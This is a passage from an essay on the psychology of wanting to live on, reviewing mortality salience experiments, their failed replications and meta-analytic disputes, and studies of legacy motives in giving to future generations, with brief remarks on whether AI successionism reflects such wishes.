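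Wisman and Goldenberg suggest that a career also offers a way to count for something, and that these women expected children to interfere with it. In the third experiment, only the women with strong career ambitions wanted fewer children after thinking about death. To test the explanation, the fourth experiment had eighty women read one of two invented newspaper articles. In one, mothers earned more than childless colleagues and liked their jobs better, and in the other, the opposite was true. After the encouraging article, women who had thought about death wanted more children than women who had not. After the discouraging one, thinking about death made no significant difference. If the explanation is right, different ways of living on compete, and fear of death strengthens the wish for whichever one fits the rest of a person's life.

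In the second experiment, the students also rated an essay praising the Netherlands. Thinking about death made the women like it more but had no effect on the men. Wisman and Goldenberg concluded that the men, having just wished for children, no longer needed patriotism. This inference is weaker than it looks because every man was asked about children before the essay, so there was no comparison group of men who thought about death and rated the essay without first being asked about children.

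Immo Fritsche and colleagues (2007) also found that reminders of death increased the wish for children. Life history theory offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve a wish for immortality. It holds that organisms divide limited resources between reproducing and other tasks, such as growing or learning, and that a dangerous environment changes the best time to reproduce. Griskevicius, Delton and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Contingency in Life History Strategies*, found that signs of danger made people who had grown up poor want children sooner, while people from wealthier homes wanted to put them off. Terror management theory doesn't obviously explain this difference.

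Better evidence for the wish to live on comes from adoption. *Self‐transcendence as a psychological parenthood motive* reports that thinking about death strengthened the wish to extend oneself beyond one's own life through children, but no other reason for having them. It also made some participants, though not all, more willing to adopt, even when the child was already 14. For these participants, the child they live on through need not be biologically their own. But children can also carry on their parents' beliefs and values, and Peraza and Soenke ask what happens to the parents' sense of immortality if the child rejects those beliefs and values. The same question arises for an AI, which can inherit beliefs and values but not genes.

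### Fame, works and nations

Fame is one way to live on in other people's minds. In *Toward understanding the fame game*, Greenberg, Kosloff and colleagues (2010) found that people who had thought about death reported a stronger desire to be famous and more interest in having a star named after them. They also liked a piece of abstract art better if they believed a celebrity had made it. Only the star finding bears specifically on the wish to be remembered after death, since people may want fame for the pleasure it brings now.

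Scott describes more relevant experiments, which involve objects. In one, thinking about death increased creativity, but mainly when people believed what they were making could outlast them. In another, thinking about death made people value old objects more than new ones. The researchers explained this by suggesting that makers live on in antiques, but people could also prefer old objects for other reasons, such as a wish for stability.

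Scott's own experiments concern nations. He reasoned that if people hope to live on through their country, thinking about death should make them expect the country to last longer. He had 102 Canadian students write about either death or dental pain, then mark, on a 17-centimetre line running from 0 to 10,000 years, how long they thought Canada would exist.

Scott's planned analysis, which used everyone's degree of attachment to Canada, found no significant effect. He then compared only the most and least attached thirds. Among the most attached, those who had written about dental pain gave Canada 3,187 years and those who had written about death gave it 6,520. The least attached gave it about 4,450 years whichever topic they had written about. Scott acknowledges that splitting a sample in this way can produce spurious results. The students could also have felt warmer towards Canada after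 thinking about death. Increased patriotism is a familiar result in this research and is not specific evidence of wanting to last.

### Human progress

A person can also hope to live on through humanity as a whole. Belief in progress supports this hope by making a short life part of a longer story of improvement. *Things will get better* (2009), by the psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues in Amsterdam, reports three experiments on this belief. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *Fearing Death?*, 33 women wrote about death or dental pain and then read an essay arguing that human progress is an illusion. Those who had written about death agreed with the essay less. In the second, reading the essay brought more death-related words to mind. In the third, strengthening people's belief in progress beforehand reduced the effects of thinking about death.

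Because these experiments did not separate technological progress from moral progress, Rutjens (2012) tested the two separately in *Start making sense*. He gave 85 students an essay attacking moral progress, technological progress or, for comparison, the Dutch railways. The students then completed word fragments, 11 of which could form death-related words. Those who read the attack on moral progress averaged 5.72 death-related words, against 4.68 for technological progress and 4.54 for the railways. The moral progress group differed significantly from the other two combined (d = 0.52), but its difference from the technology group alone fell just short of significance.

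Rutjens then asked a representative sample of 276 Dutch adults to rate their expectations for the next decade on a slider from −10 (decline) to +10 (progress). Among less religious people, those who had written about death rated expected moral progress about two points higher than those who had written about dental pain. Writing about death did not significantly change religious people's answers or anyone's expectations of technology, although most people may already be so sure of technological progress that a reminder of death can barely raise their expectations.

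On this evidence, a technologist who sees AI only as a powerful machine should get little comfort from it when facing death. To provide that comfort, AI would need to look like an improvement in humanity itself, and some successionists do describe it as wiser or kinder than people. But progress may comfort people for reasons unrelated to death. *Yes we can* (Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2010) describes belief in progress as compensating for a lack of control over one's life, and people building a technology they cannot fully predict might well feel they lack control.

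### Heaven or posterity

Literal immortality is the continued existence of the person, through an afterlife, life extension or a copied mind. If people want symbolic immortality because they fear death, those who expect to survive death should need it less. Mark Dechesne and colleagues (2003) tested this by having people read an essay that argued either for or against life after death. Some then thought about their own death, and all of them rated the accuracy of a flattering description of their personality. Thinking about death raised these ratings only among those who had read the essay against an afterlife. In a further experiment, it made people strive for and defend their values more, again only after that essay. Because Dechesne and colleagues assigned the essays at random, existing differences between believers and non-believers cannot explain the results.

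Scott looked for the same trade-off in his research on nations. He repeated the Canadian study online with 272 Americans and added a questionnaire about the afterlife. Thinking about death raised estimates of how long the United States would last by about 1,970 years, but only among people who identified strongly with the country and had little belief in an afterlife. The combined effect of these three factors accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in estimates. Participants answered the afterlife questions last, and thinking about death had already lowered belief in an afterlife among strongly attached Americans and perhaps raised it slightly among weakly attached ones. Scott takes this to mean that people facing death commit to one route to immortality and give up the others, but it also shows that thinking about death affected who was counted as a believer.

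The published research has more participants. *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (Dolan, 2021) reports that Scott and two colleagues found the effect in 90 Canadian students but failed to repeat it with another 116. While looking for the reason, they identified afterlife belief as a possible explanation. They then ran four studies with a total of 1,012 Americans, and the effect again depended on strong attachment to the country and weak belief in an afterlife. Non-believers who expected the United States to last longer also feared death less. The afterlife hypothesis came out of a failed replication, which is a reason for suspicion, but testing it on new people was the right response.

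Religion complicates the trade-off. It offers both kinds of immortality at once, as In-Mind's *Death and deities* points out, because a believer may expect heaven and also feel part of a church that will outlast her. *Where, O death, is thy sting?* reports that in two studies with 1,137 participants, belief in an afterlife was linked to less fear of death only among people who valued religion for its own sake.

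People who reject an afterlife do not necessarily find a worldly substitute as good. Heflick and Goldenberg found that an argument against atheism protected atheists from concerns about death, while an argument supporting atheism did not. If defending one's worldview were all that mattered, the supporting argument should have been the protective one. Some non-believers may therefore still want to survive themselves, and would prefer life extension or uploading to any heir.

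### When nobody is left to remember

Symbolic immortality usually depends on other people surviving. A novelist can live on in her readers' minds only while she has readers, but an immortal soul would survive without them. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) therefore expected people who believe firmly in an immortal soul to be less troubled by the end of humanity. In two studies, these believers were less resistant to an article predicting that end. Levesque (2016), in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*, reports that they were no more inclined to accept an unrelated scientific article, so they were not simply more trusting.

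In three more studies, with 80, 144 and 74 participants, some people answered questions that made them think about symbolic immortality. Among believers in a soul, those who answered these questions agreed with the article less than those who did not. In the second of these studies, they also agreed with it less than believers who had thought about their own death or about dental pain. In the last study, the end of the world was set 50 to 200 years in the future, to rule out worry about relatives as an explanation, and the pattern was the same. This did not rule out concern for strangers, because thinking about one's effect on future people might remind anyone that those people matter and so make their extinction harder to accept for their sake.

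The studies measured whether people agreed with a prediction, not whether they welcomed it. Newer research comes closer to measuring what people would do about it. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes a survey by Matthew Billet and colleagues in which a third of participants expected the world to end in their lifetimes. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, those who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support measures to prevent global catastrophes, and those who thought humans are causing it supported more extreme action.

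Together with Lifshin's results, this makes it hard to explain successionism by the wish to live on. People who rely on human memory for their immortality should be especially opposed to human extinction, and an engineer without religious faith seems likely to be one of them. The explanation works only if the engineer counts the AI as a survivor who can replace readers, pupils and grandchildren. Lifshin and colleagues' article predicted humanity's end without offering such a successor.

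## Whether reminders of death really change what people value

In most experiments that link thoughts of death to children, fame or nations, participants write about a topic, wait, and then rate something. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) describe the most common version in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*. Participants write about death or dental pain, then answer 20 questions about their mood, which creates the delay. They then read two short essays, one praising their country and one criticising it, and rate how much they like each writer, how intelligent the writer seems and how far they agree. The researchers subtract the rating of the critical essay from the rating of the patriotic one. Terror management theory predicts a wider gap among people who wrote about death.

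In 2010, Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled several hundred mortality salience experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.82. If that were the true effect, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 72 per cent of the time, a large difference for two short writing tasks. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad calculate from the same review that the median experiment had only about 23 people per condition. In groups that small, a difference must reach about d = 0.6 to be significant, so publication bias could have greatly inflated the average.

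### Two experiments on patriotism

Sætrevik and Sjåstad preregistered two experiments. In the first, 101 Norwegian students wrote about death or toothache and later rated essays for and against Norway. On a nine-point scale, those who wrote about death preferred the patriotic essay by 2.3 points, and those who wrote about toothache preferred it by 2.4. Writing about death also had no significant effect on students' support for democratic rights after a terrorist attack, their heart rhythms, or how quickly they named the colour of death-related words.

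A defender of the theory could object that the students did not do the usual mood questionnaire and had other tasks between the writing and the patriotic essays. For the second experiment, Sætrevik and Sjåstad recruited 784 Americans online and included the questionnaire. Participants preferred the pro-American essay by 1.15 points after writing about death and by 1.17 after writing about toothache (d = 0.01). They had not skipped the writing task, since 98 per cent of the answers were relevant. An experiment of this size would almost certainly detect an effect half as large as Burke and colleagues' average, and would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one a quarter as large.

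Participants also divided an imaginary million-dollar lottery prize between themselves, their relatives, their friends and charities. Sætrevik and Sjåstad reasoned that people who want a wide circle to remember them should give more outside the family after thinking about death. Norwegians who had thought about death gave more to friends and charities than those who had not (23.1 per cent of the prize, against 16.9), but the difference was not significant. Americans who had thought about death gave significantly less (12.7 per cent, against 14.8). One could explain the American result by saying that people hold on to their money when they feel threatened. Sætrevik and Sjåstad complain that the theory makes such explanations too easy to find after the fact, so it is hard to say what result would count against it.

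They also point to a registered report, a format in which reviewers judge the design before anyone collects data. Its three experiments on the same question found no support for the effect.

### Twenty-one laboratories

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) set out to test whether expert advice helps researchers repeat a finding. It used a 1994 experiment by Jeff Greenberg and others, in which Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for a pro-American writer than those who had thought about watching television. Twenty-one American laboratories tested 2,220 people. A randomly chosen half of the laboratories had to design their own version from the published article without asking experts. The others followed a protocol that Klein's team had worked out with several of the original researchers.

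Neither group of laboratories found the effect, so the project could not show whether advice helps. The final analysis appeared in 2022. According to Lakens (2022), it covered 1,550 people in 17 laboratories and gave g = 0.07, where g is d corrected for small samples. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from −0.03 to 0.17. The top of that range is about a fifth of the 2010 average.

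Defenders of the theory objected, among other things, to the timing. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019), in a post also titled *Many Labs 4*, acknowledge that one of the original authors would not have run the study then, and that the effect might depend on the political climate. But they argue that if 21 trained laboratories with expert help cannot produce an effect, researchers need a convincing demonstration before they rely on it.

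Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (the last a founder of the theory) argued in 2020 that Klein's team had broken its own preregistered plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people per condition in each laboratory. When they included only laboratories that met this standard, they found a significant effect. The original researchers had also advised that the effect might appear only among white, American-born participants, or only among those who also identified strongly with the United States.

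Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, thought several of these choices were defensible, so they analyzed all 45 distinct data sets that the choices could produce. For each one they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, in this case that death reminders have no effect and that they have the same positive effect in every laboratory. A factor of 5 for no effect means the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as if there is a shared positive one.

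| Whose choice of data | People | Laboratories | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues, all eligible participants | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 for no effect |
| Chatard and colleagues, all eligible participants | 699 | 7 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 for no effect |
| Chatard and colleagues, strongly identified Americans only | 225 | 7 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 1.3 for an effect |
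| Hoogeveen and colleagues, everyone with usable data | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 for no effect |

Only two of the 45 data sets favoured an effect, and they did so very weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7. The more people an analysis included, the more strongly it favoured no effect. Chatard and colleagues may well be right about the preregistered plan, but following their strictest version discards about nine-tenths of the data. The remaining data can't settle the question, because the interval from −0.12 to 0.49 is consistent with both no effect and a sizeable one. The broad claim that reminders of death make Americans in general more patriotic was therefore poorly supported. The narrower claim, that they do this to strongly patriotic Americans under an expert's protocol, has still not had a large test.

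### The reminder does bring death to mind

A failed replication does not show why the effect did not appear. The writing task may not have made people think about death, or it may have done so without changing their values.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier link in *Registered Replication Report*, with 3,447 students across 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote online about either death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, and half first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered questions about it. In one version of the word task, students filled in the gaps in 25 words, six of which could become words such as "coffin" or "grave". In the other, they made five words from a set of letters.

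Students who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more death-related words in the first task (95% interval 0.06 to 0.29) and produced 0.06 more in the second (0.01 to 0.10). Individual scores on the first task typically varied by about one word, so the effect on that task is about d = 0.17. The reminder made death slightly easier to think of afterwards.

Among students who had written about death, those who read about the hotel first completed 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who went straight to the word task. Most terror management researchers expect a delay to have the opposite effect. They put a task between the writing and the ratings because they expect thoughts of death to come back more strongly once people stop suppressing them. The result also conflicts with an earlier meta-analysis by Steinman and Updegraff, which concluded that longer delays bring more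 thoughts of death. Rife and colleagues' study is preregistered and much larger than the usual experiment, which is a reason to trust it more, though they tried only one kind of delay.

Rife and colleagues collected their data over about a year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They suggest that the talk of illness at the time could have made the effect larger than usual. It could also have made the effect smaller, since the students who wrote about dental pain were living through the same pandemic.

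Rife and colleagues did not measure anybody's values, so their result is compatible with the null result of Many Labs 4. Perhaps a reminder that produces only a fraction of an extra death-related word is too weak to make people defend their culture, or perhaps thinking about death does not have that effect at all. Rife and colleagues also raise the possibility that their result is not specific to death, since psychologists can get people to think about almost anything by asking them to write about it. Someone who has just described baking bread would probably find it easier to complete "LO _ F", but that would not show that bread has a special place in the human mind.

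### Eight hundred studies, and what to make of them

Replications can cover only a few designs, whereas a meta-analysis can take in everything. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, gathered between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. A plain average of these would inherit the bias of the journals, so they used several methods that try to correct for it. The methods gave different answers:

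- *Selection models* estimate how much less likely a non-significant result is to reach print, then work out what the average would be if every result had. They gave g = 0.36, or r = 0.18.
- *Regression methods* (PET and PEESE) look at whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and extend the trend to an imaginary study with no sampling error. They gave an average between −0.20 and −0.03, so on this method the typical effect is close to zero or slightly the wrong way round.
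- An average that gives priority to studies with adequate numbers of participants (WAAP-WLS) gave a significant positive effect.
- *P-curve* and *z-curve* use the significant results to estimate how often an exact repetition would be significant again. The answers were about 25 and 19 per cent.

The methods disagree partly because each depends on an assumption about something that can't be observed. The regression methods treat larger effects in small studies as a sign of bias. Chen and colleagues distrust these methods here because they can underestimate the effect when researchers have both left out null results and tried several analyses until one worked. Both have probably happened in this literature. Selection models assume that the true effects of different studies form a bell curve. The curve here is so wide (its standard deviation is 0.72) that 95 per cent of true effects would lie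 between −1.05 and 1.77. Reminders of death would then have the opposite of the predicted effect in nearly a third of studies, yet only about 2 per cent of the collected estimates were negative.

Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects. They also conclude that most had too few participants and that many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to assume an effect size of r = 0.18 and to follow expert guidance on the procedure closely.

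The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reached a much harsher verdict from the same data in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management*. He estimates that only about 11 per cent of the studies would have produced a significant result before journals filtered them, with an interval from 5 to 21 per cent. Because that interval includes the 5 per cent that chance alone would produce, he thinks it impossible to rule out that all but 15 of the significant findings are false positives. Those 15 have results too strong to be luck, but they could come from real effects, errors or fraud. He had estimated a similar 14 per cent in Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022), using test results that a program extracted from articles.

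But if the data cannot rule out that every finding is false, they cannot rule out a small real effect either. One of the models Schimmack fits to the data assumes that all the studies have the same low but genuine power.

His later criticism is more serious. In Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack reports that Chen and colleagues entered some F statistics as if they were t statistics. In a comparison of two groups, F is the square of t. If a study with 28 people per group reports F = 9, the correct t is 3, which gives d = 0.8, but entering 9 as t gives d = 2.4. Schimmack says that after he corrected the figures, the selection model's average fell to d = 0.17, another method gave 0.12, and most of the spread between studies disappeared. If he is right, the methods disagreed mainly because of a coding mistake, and r = 0.18 is about twice as large as it should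 be.

Other evidence also suggests a smaller effect than Chen and colleagues found. In Many Labs 4, the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.17, though the project tested only one outcome. Jost, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *The Politics of Fear*, found that death reminders had only a small effect on political conservatism (r = 0.08 to 0.13, or d of roughly 0.16 to 0.26). Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, including Burke, who led the 2010 review, pooled 64 results in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?* to test whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm they have just had in mind. They found g = 0.34, but correcting for bias reduced that estimate.

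### How many people an experiment needs

Whether the older experiments could have found the effect depends on its size. An experiment's *power* is the probability that it gives a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

To calculate the power, first convert r into d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.36 / √(1 − 0.0324) ≈ 0.37

The number of people needed in each group, for 80 per cent power and the usual 5 per cent threshold, is approximately

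n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The formula gives about 117 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation raises this to 118. Chen and colleagues estimate that past studies averaged about 28 people per group. Groups of 28 give roughly 27 per cent power, so nearly three in four such experiments would miss a real effect. To detect it, an experiment of that size would have to observe a difference of at least d = 0.54, about 50 per cent larger than the true effect.

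| True effect (d) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 28 per group | Power with 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 (the 2010 average) | 25 | 85% | nearly 100% |
| 0.37 (Chen and colleagues' advice) | 118 | 27% | 95% |
| 0.15 (between Schimmack's two estimates) | about 700 | 9% | 32% |

Chen and colleagues recommend 200 people per group, which is more than enough if their estimate of the effect size is right but far too few if Schimmack's is. The calculation also makes the published record look odd, because if experiments with 28 people per group succeed a quarter of the time, a literature that reported every result would contain about three failures for every success.

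Wisman and Goldenberg's first experiment, on how many children Dutch students want, shows how hard it is to tell whether reminders of death change what people value. Its two groups of 20 men differed by a d of about 0.9. If the true effect were 0.37, an experiment of that size would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. A similar gap appeared among the men in all three experiments, so either thoughts of death affect the wish for children far more than they affect most things, or these results are not a fair sample of what other researchers would find. Without a large preregistered replication, there is no good way to tell which, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the result.

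### Which parts of the theory stand

Everyone in this dispute accepts that people want to live and know they will die. There is now good evidence that writing about one's own death makes death-related thoughts come to mind slightly more easily. The idea that these thoughts go away and then return more strongly after a few minutes is doubtful, because they faded in the largest test.

The theory's reputation rests mostly on its most doubtful claim, that reminders of death make people cling to their worldview. Large preregistered experiments have not found this effect on patriotism, where it should have been most likely to appear. There may still be a small effect, or a larger one among particular people, but no one has replicably shown who those people are.

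The large replications left other parts of the theory largely untested. None examined whether an attack on someone's worldview brings death to mind, as in the experiment in which Canadians read an article mocking hockey and poutine. Nor did any examine whether self-esteem or a sense of living on reduces the fear of death. No large replication has contradicted these claims, but they warrant little confidence because some of the supporting experiments are old and small and the surveys are correlational.

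None of this shows that people have no wish to live on. The replications measured whether two writing tasks change people's answers a few minutes later, and a wish can be strong without changing in that time. A woman who has made a will, labelled the family photographs and taught her grandson to prune the apple trees already cares about what she leaves behind and knows that she will die, so writing about death may not make her care more. If an experimenter found no difference between her and a similar woman who had written about toothache, it would be wrong to conclude that neither cared.

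The wish to live on may have little to do with fear. Lifton, for one, traced it to a need for connection with other generations. So people might still want to live on even if terror management theory, which attributes the wish to fear of death, is wrong. But anyone who says that engineers dream of AI heirs because they are afraid of dying needs better evidence than the mortality salience experiments.

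## The wish to leave a legacy in decisions about future people

If people want to leave something behind, the wish should show in what they give up for those who come after them, whether or not it comes from fear of death. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, who studies management at Duke University, has worked for more than two decades on such choices, which she calls *intergenerational dilemmas* because the interests of the people deciding conflict with those of the people who later live with the result. *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) uses the word "generation" loosely, for anyone who holds a role for a time and then makes way for someone else. A retiring board and its replacement are two generations, and so are two people who take part in the same experiment on different days.

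### Later, and for someone else

People value a benefit less when it is delayed, and less again when it goes to someone else. Psychologists call both tendencies discounting, and both apply to a benefit for a future stranger. Suppose someone values a dollar next year at 80 cents and a dollar for a stranger today at 50 cents. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which values a dollar for a stranger next year at 40 cents.

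Wade-Benzoni tested this by giving staff at an American university $7 to divide between themselves and a later participant, as Hurlstone, Price and colleagues describe in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. The staff knew that whatever they left would grow by half. They left less if the next person was coming in six months rather than the same day, and less if that person was a student at another university rather than a colleague at their own.

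People also tend to believe that whatever they leave is fair. Wade-Benzoni and three colleagues asked how much one group ought to leave the next. People in the earlier group named a smaller amount than those in the later group, and neutral advisers nearly agreed with the later group. The bias therefore seems to lie with those who hold the resource.

Feeling close to future people can make decision makers more generous toward them. In a scenario about overfishing, participants who felt more affinity with future fishers chose to catch less. But when Wade-Benzoni varied both closeness and delay in a task with money, only people who felt close to the recipient and expected a short delay were more generous than the others. If that holds generally, feeling close to people a century away may do little to increase generosity toward them.

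### Why distance might help

Future people cannot bargain, complain or retaliate, and in many experiments people in power exploit this. When the other side is completely helpless, however, people often feel responsible for it. Wade-Benzoni and Tost describe an experiment in which participants who had first thought about power felt responsible for the next group whatever its prospects. Other participants felt as responsible only when the next group might end up with nothing. Wade-Benzoni and Tost want further tests of this finding, and they point out that a manager with complete power over future people may instead feel responsible to the company that gave him the power.

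How much people leave to later generations also depends on what earlier ones left them. Participants who had received a generous share from the previous group tended to be generous to the next one. Many said they felt a need to repay a debt, and because their benefactors had gone, they passed the benefit on. People who believe their predecessors short-changed them may leave less in turn, even if those predecessors thought they were being fair.

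The legacy motive gives delay a value of its own. A botanist might be able to give her seed collection either to a colleague who would use it this year or to a gene bank that will open after her death. Discounting favours the colleague, but if she wants some effect of her life to continue, the gene bank offers her something the colleague can't. Wade-Benzoni and Tost argue that such a gift connects the giver with values she wants to stand for and people she cares about, and that the passage of time makes the connection feel lasting. They conclude that helping future people can be a form of self-interest.

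Most people want their legacy to be good, which may explain why they treat burdens differently from benefits. Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky's *Leaving a legacy* found in six experiments that people worried more about their legacy, and were more generous to the next group, when passing on burdens than when passing on benefits. In ordinary negotiations, by contrast, burdens make people more selfish. Wade-Benzoni and Tost suggest that burying toxic waste feels like doing harm, while using up the fish feels only like failing to help. They also tell the story of Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, who is said to have founded his prizes after a newspaper mistook his brother's death for his own and called him a merchant of death.

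### The lottery experiment

In a 2006 chapter, *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, Wade-Benzoni predicted that people who had been thinking about their own death would do more for future generations than for needy people alive today. She tested the prediction with Tost, Hernandez and Larrick in *It’s Only a Matter of Time* (2012). This is the study with the airline passenger and the $1,000 lottery. Association for Psychological Science's *Legacy in Mind* describes the procedure:

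1. The researchers entered each volunteer in a lottery for $1,000.
2. The volunteers read a newspaper article, supposedly for some other purpose. For some it was about a passenger's death in a freak accident on an aeroplane, and for others it was an unemotional human-interest story.
3. They learned that they could give any part of their winnings to a charity for impoverished communities. The researchers told some that the money would help people now, and others that it would help people at some future date.
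4. Each volunteer decided how much to give.

This produces four groups, and the prediction concerns how they differ from one another:

| | Charity helps people now | Charity helps people later |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral story | Larger gifts | Smaller gifts |
| Story about a death | Smaller gifts | Larger gifts |

Volunteers who had read the neutral story favoured people alive now, as discounting predicts, while those who had read about the death favoured future people. Wade-Benzoni and Tost, in an early account of this research, add that reminders of death increased gifts to future people and reduced gifts to present ones. So the reminders did not simply make people kinder. Wade-Benzoni and Tost think that people who feel threatened protect themselves in whatever way is available, by giving when a gift can extend them into the future and keeping the money when it can't.

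In a second experiment, volunteers played the vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new source of energy. They decided how much the company should use immediately and how much should go to recipients who would make better use of it, either now or in the future. Thoughts of death again shifted their choices towards future recipients. After deciding, volunteers rated their affinity with the recipient organisation, and the researchers concluded that this feeling explained the shift. But volunteers who had just been generous had a reason to report feeling close to the recipient.

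Reminders of death may also make people value the future more in general. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, Kelley and Schmeichel (2015) asked 118 people to choose between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. People who had thought about death wanted $66.67 to wait, while those who had thought about dental pain wanted $72.84. The choice didn't involve a legacy, since the money was for the participants themselves. A general shift towards the future could account for part of the lottery result, though it doesn't obviously explain why people gave less to those in need today.

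The evidence from a different test is weaker. In *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*, more people put the needs of future generations first after writing about death than after writing about grocery shopping. But the death group did not differ significantly from people who wrote about a visit to the dentist, so any unpleasant topic might have had the same effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's experiments with an imaginary lottery prize are also inconclusive, because their only significant result, among Americans, fits Wade-Benzoni's finding about present recipients. Reminders of death have fared badly in large replications on patriotism, so the reversal in the lottery experiment needs a large preregistered test.

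### Asking people what they want to leave

The legacy motive can affect behaviour without reminders of death. When Zaval and colleagues had people write about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, the writers gave about a dollar more to an environmental charity than people who wrote nothing. In an earlier pilot study, the quarter of participants with the strongest legacy motives offered $3.41 of a possible $10 prize, against $1.75 for the quarter with the weakest.

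The essay also affected what people said about climate change. Those who wrote it averaged 5.39 on a seven-point scale of belief, compared with 5.11 for the others (d = 0.23). They also planned to do slightly more about it, scoring 3.05 against 2.73 on a six-point scale (d = 0.36). The belief scale included "I feel a responsibility to reduce my personal contribution to climate change", so the essay may have changed people's sense of duty more than their view of the facts. In follow-up experiments, legacy prompts seemed to change behaviour only where people felt they had some control over what would happen.

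The best evidence comes from Jessica Paek, Daniela Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, who ran four preregistered studies with 3,656 people in all. They call their finding the Andrew Carnegie effect, after the steel magnate who thought it a disgrace to die rich. The British Psychological Society's *Could reminding the rich of their legacy encourage charitable giving?* (2024) describes each study.

In the first study, 1,524 parents divided an imaginary $100,000 between their grandchildren's college education, an inheritance for their children, cancer research and scholarships. Beforehand, some wrote about the lasting impact they would like to have on future generations. Others wrote about how conscious they were of other people's opinions, or about who they would be in the future, and a fourth group wrote nothing. Those who had written about their impact gave more to the public causes than any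 other group. Neither the effort of writing nor reflection on oneself was enough to produce the effect, which addresses the weakness in Zaval's comparison group.

Because the sum was fixed, giving more to cancer research meant giving less to the family. On its own, the result could mean that people's concern had spread beyond their relatives or that it had moved away from them. The second study repeated the finding and also asked people who they thought deserved the same moral consideration as their loved ones. Those who had reflected on their legacy were more likely to include future generations, which suggests that their concern had spread.

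The other two studies involved actual choices. Of 486 people who read about ways to pledge money to charity, 23 per cent made a pledge after the legacy task and 15 per cent after a control task. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 15 percentage points. A pledge is also easier to make than a payment. In the last study, participants gave a $1 bonus either to charity or to their children's future, and more chose charity after the legacy task. Few parents would think a dollar makes much difference to a child's future, so the result is weak evidence of what they would put in a will. Goya-Tocchetto told the University at Buffalo (2023) that the effect on individual giving is small to medium.

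A later paper, *From Telling a Life Story to Creating One* (Goya-Tocchetto, Paek and Wade-Benzoni, 2026), proposes a theoretical explanation in which reflecting on a legacy makes future people seem closer and more concrete, and so easier to care about. The model does not rely on fear of death.

Studies that ask people to reflect on their legacy are better evidence that the motive exists than studies that remind them of death. The reflection studies are larger, and the strongest are preregistered, but their purpose is easier to guess. A person who has just described how she wants to benefit future generations, and is then asked to choose between scholarships and her own children, may see which answer the researchers expect. Someone who has read a newspaper story about an accident is less likely to. Researchers could reduce the problem by having a comparison group write about the needs of future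 generations without mentioning their own part in meeting them. If that group gave as much, the wish for a personal legacy would not explain the giving.

### The climate game

Many sacrifices for future people work only if others make them too. Hurlstone and colleagues studied this with 180 people at an Australian university, in 30 groups of six. Each player had $40 to spend and a further $45 at risk. In each of ten rounds, players put $0, $2 or $4 into a shared climate account. The $45 was safe if the group put in at least $120 in total; otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that every player would lose it. Players kept whatever they had not spent of the $40.

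In ten of the groups, successful players received their $45 in cash the next day. Paying a fair share of $20 made sense because a player could finish with $65. In the other twenty groups, the $45 paid for planting trees that would store carbon for 80 years, so a selfish player did best by paying nothing and leaving with $40. Ten of these twenty groups also read three short messages during the game. One said that death is certain but our actions leave footprints, one described the helplessness of future generations, and one recalled the soldiers of the Second World War and urged readers to pass on what they had received.

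| What happened to the $45 | Average paid in by a group | Groups that reached $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | $116.80 | 9 of 10 |
| Trees for future generations | $77.20 | 2 of 10 |
| Trees, with the three messages | $105.20 | 7 of 10 |

The messages seem to have restored most of the successes lost when the benefit went to future people. But each condition had only ten groups. Hurlstone and colleagues report that the difference between two and seven successes is statistically significant (p = 0.033), whereas an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

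It is also unclear whether legacy motives caused the result. The messages told readers that they had a duty to act on climate change and that their grandchildren would suffer if they failed. The groups without messages read nothing in their place, so ordinary persuasion could explain the result. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they chose not to measure whether the messages had strengthened legacy motives because the questions might have revealed the study's purpose. They also suggest that players paid more because they expected the rest of the group to pay more, which would involve trust as much as concern for posterity.

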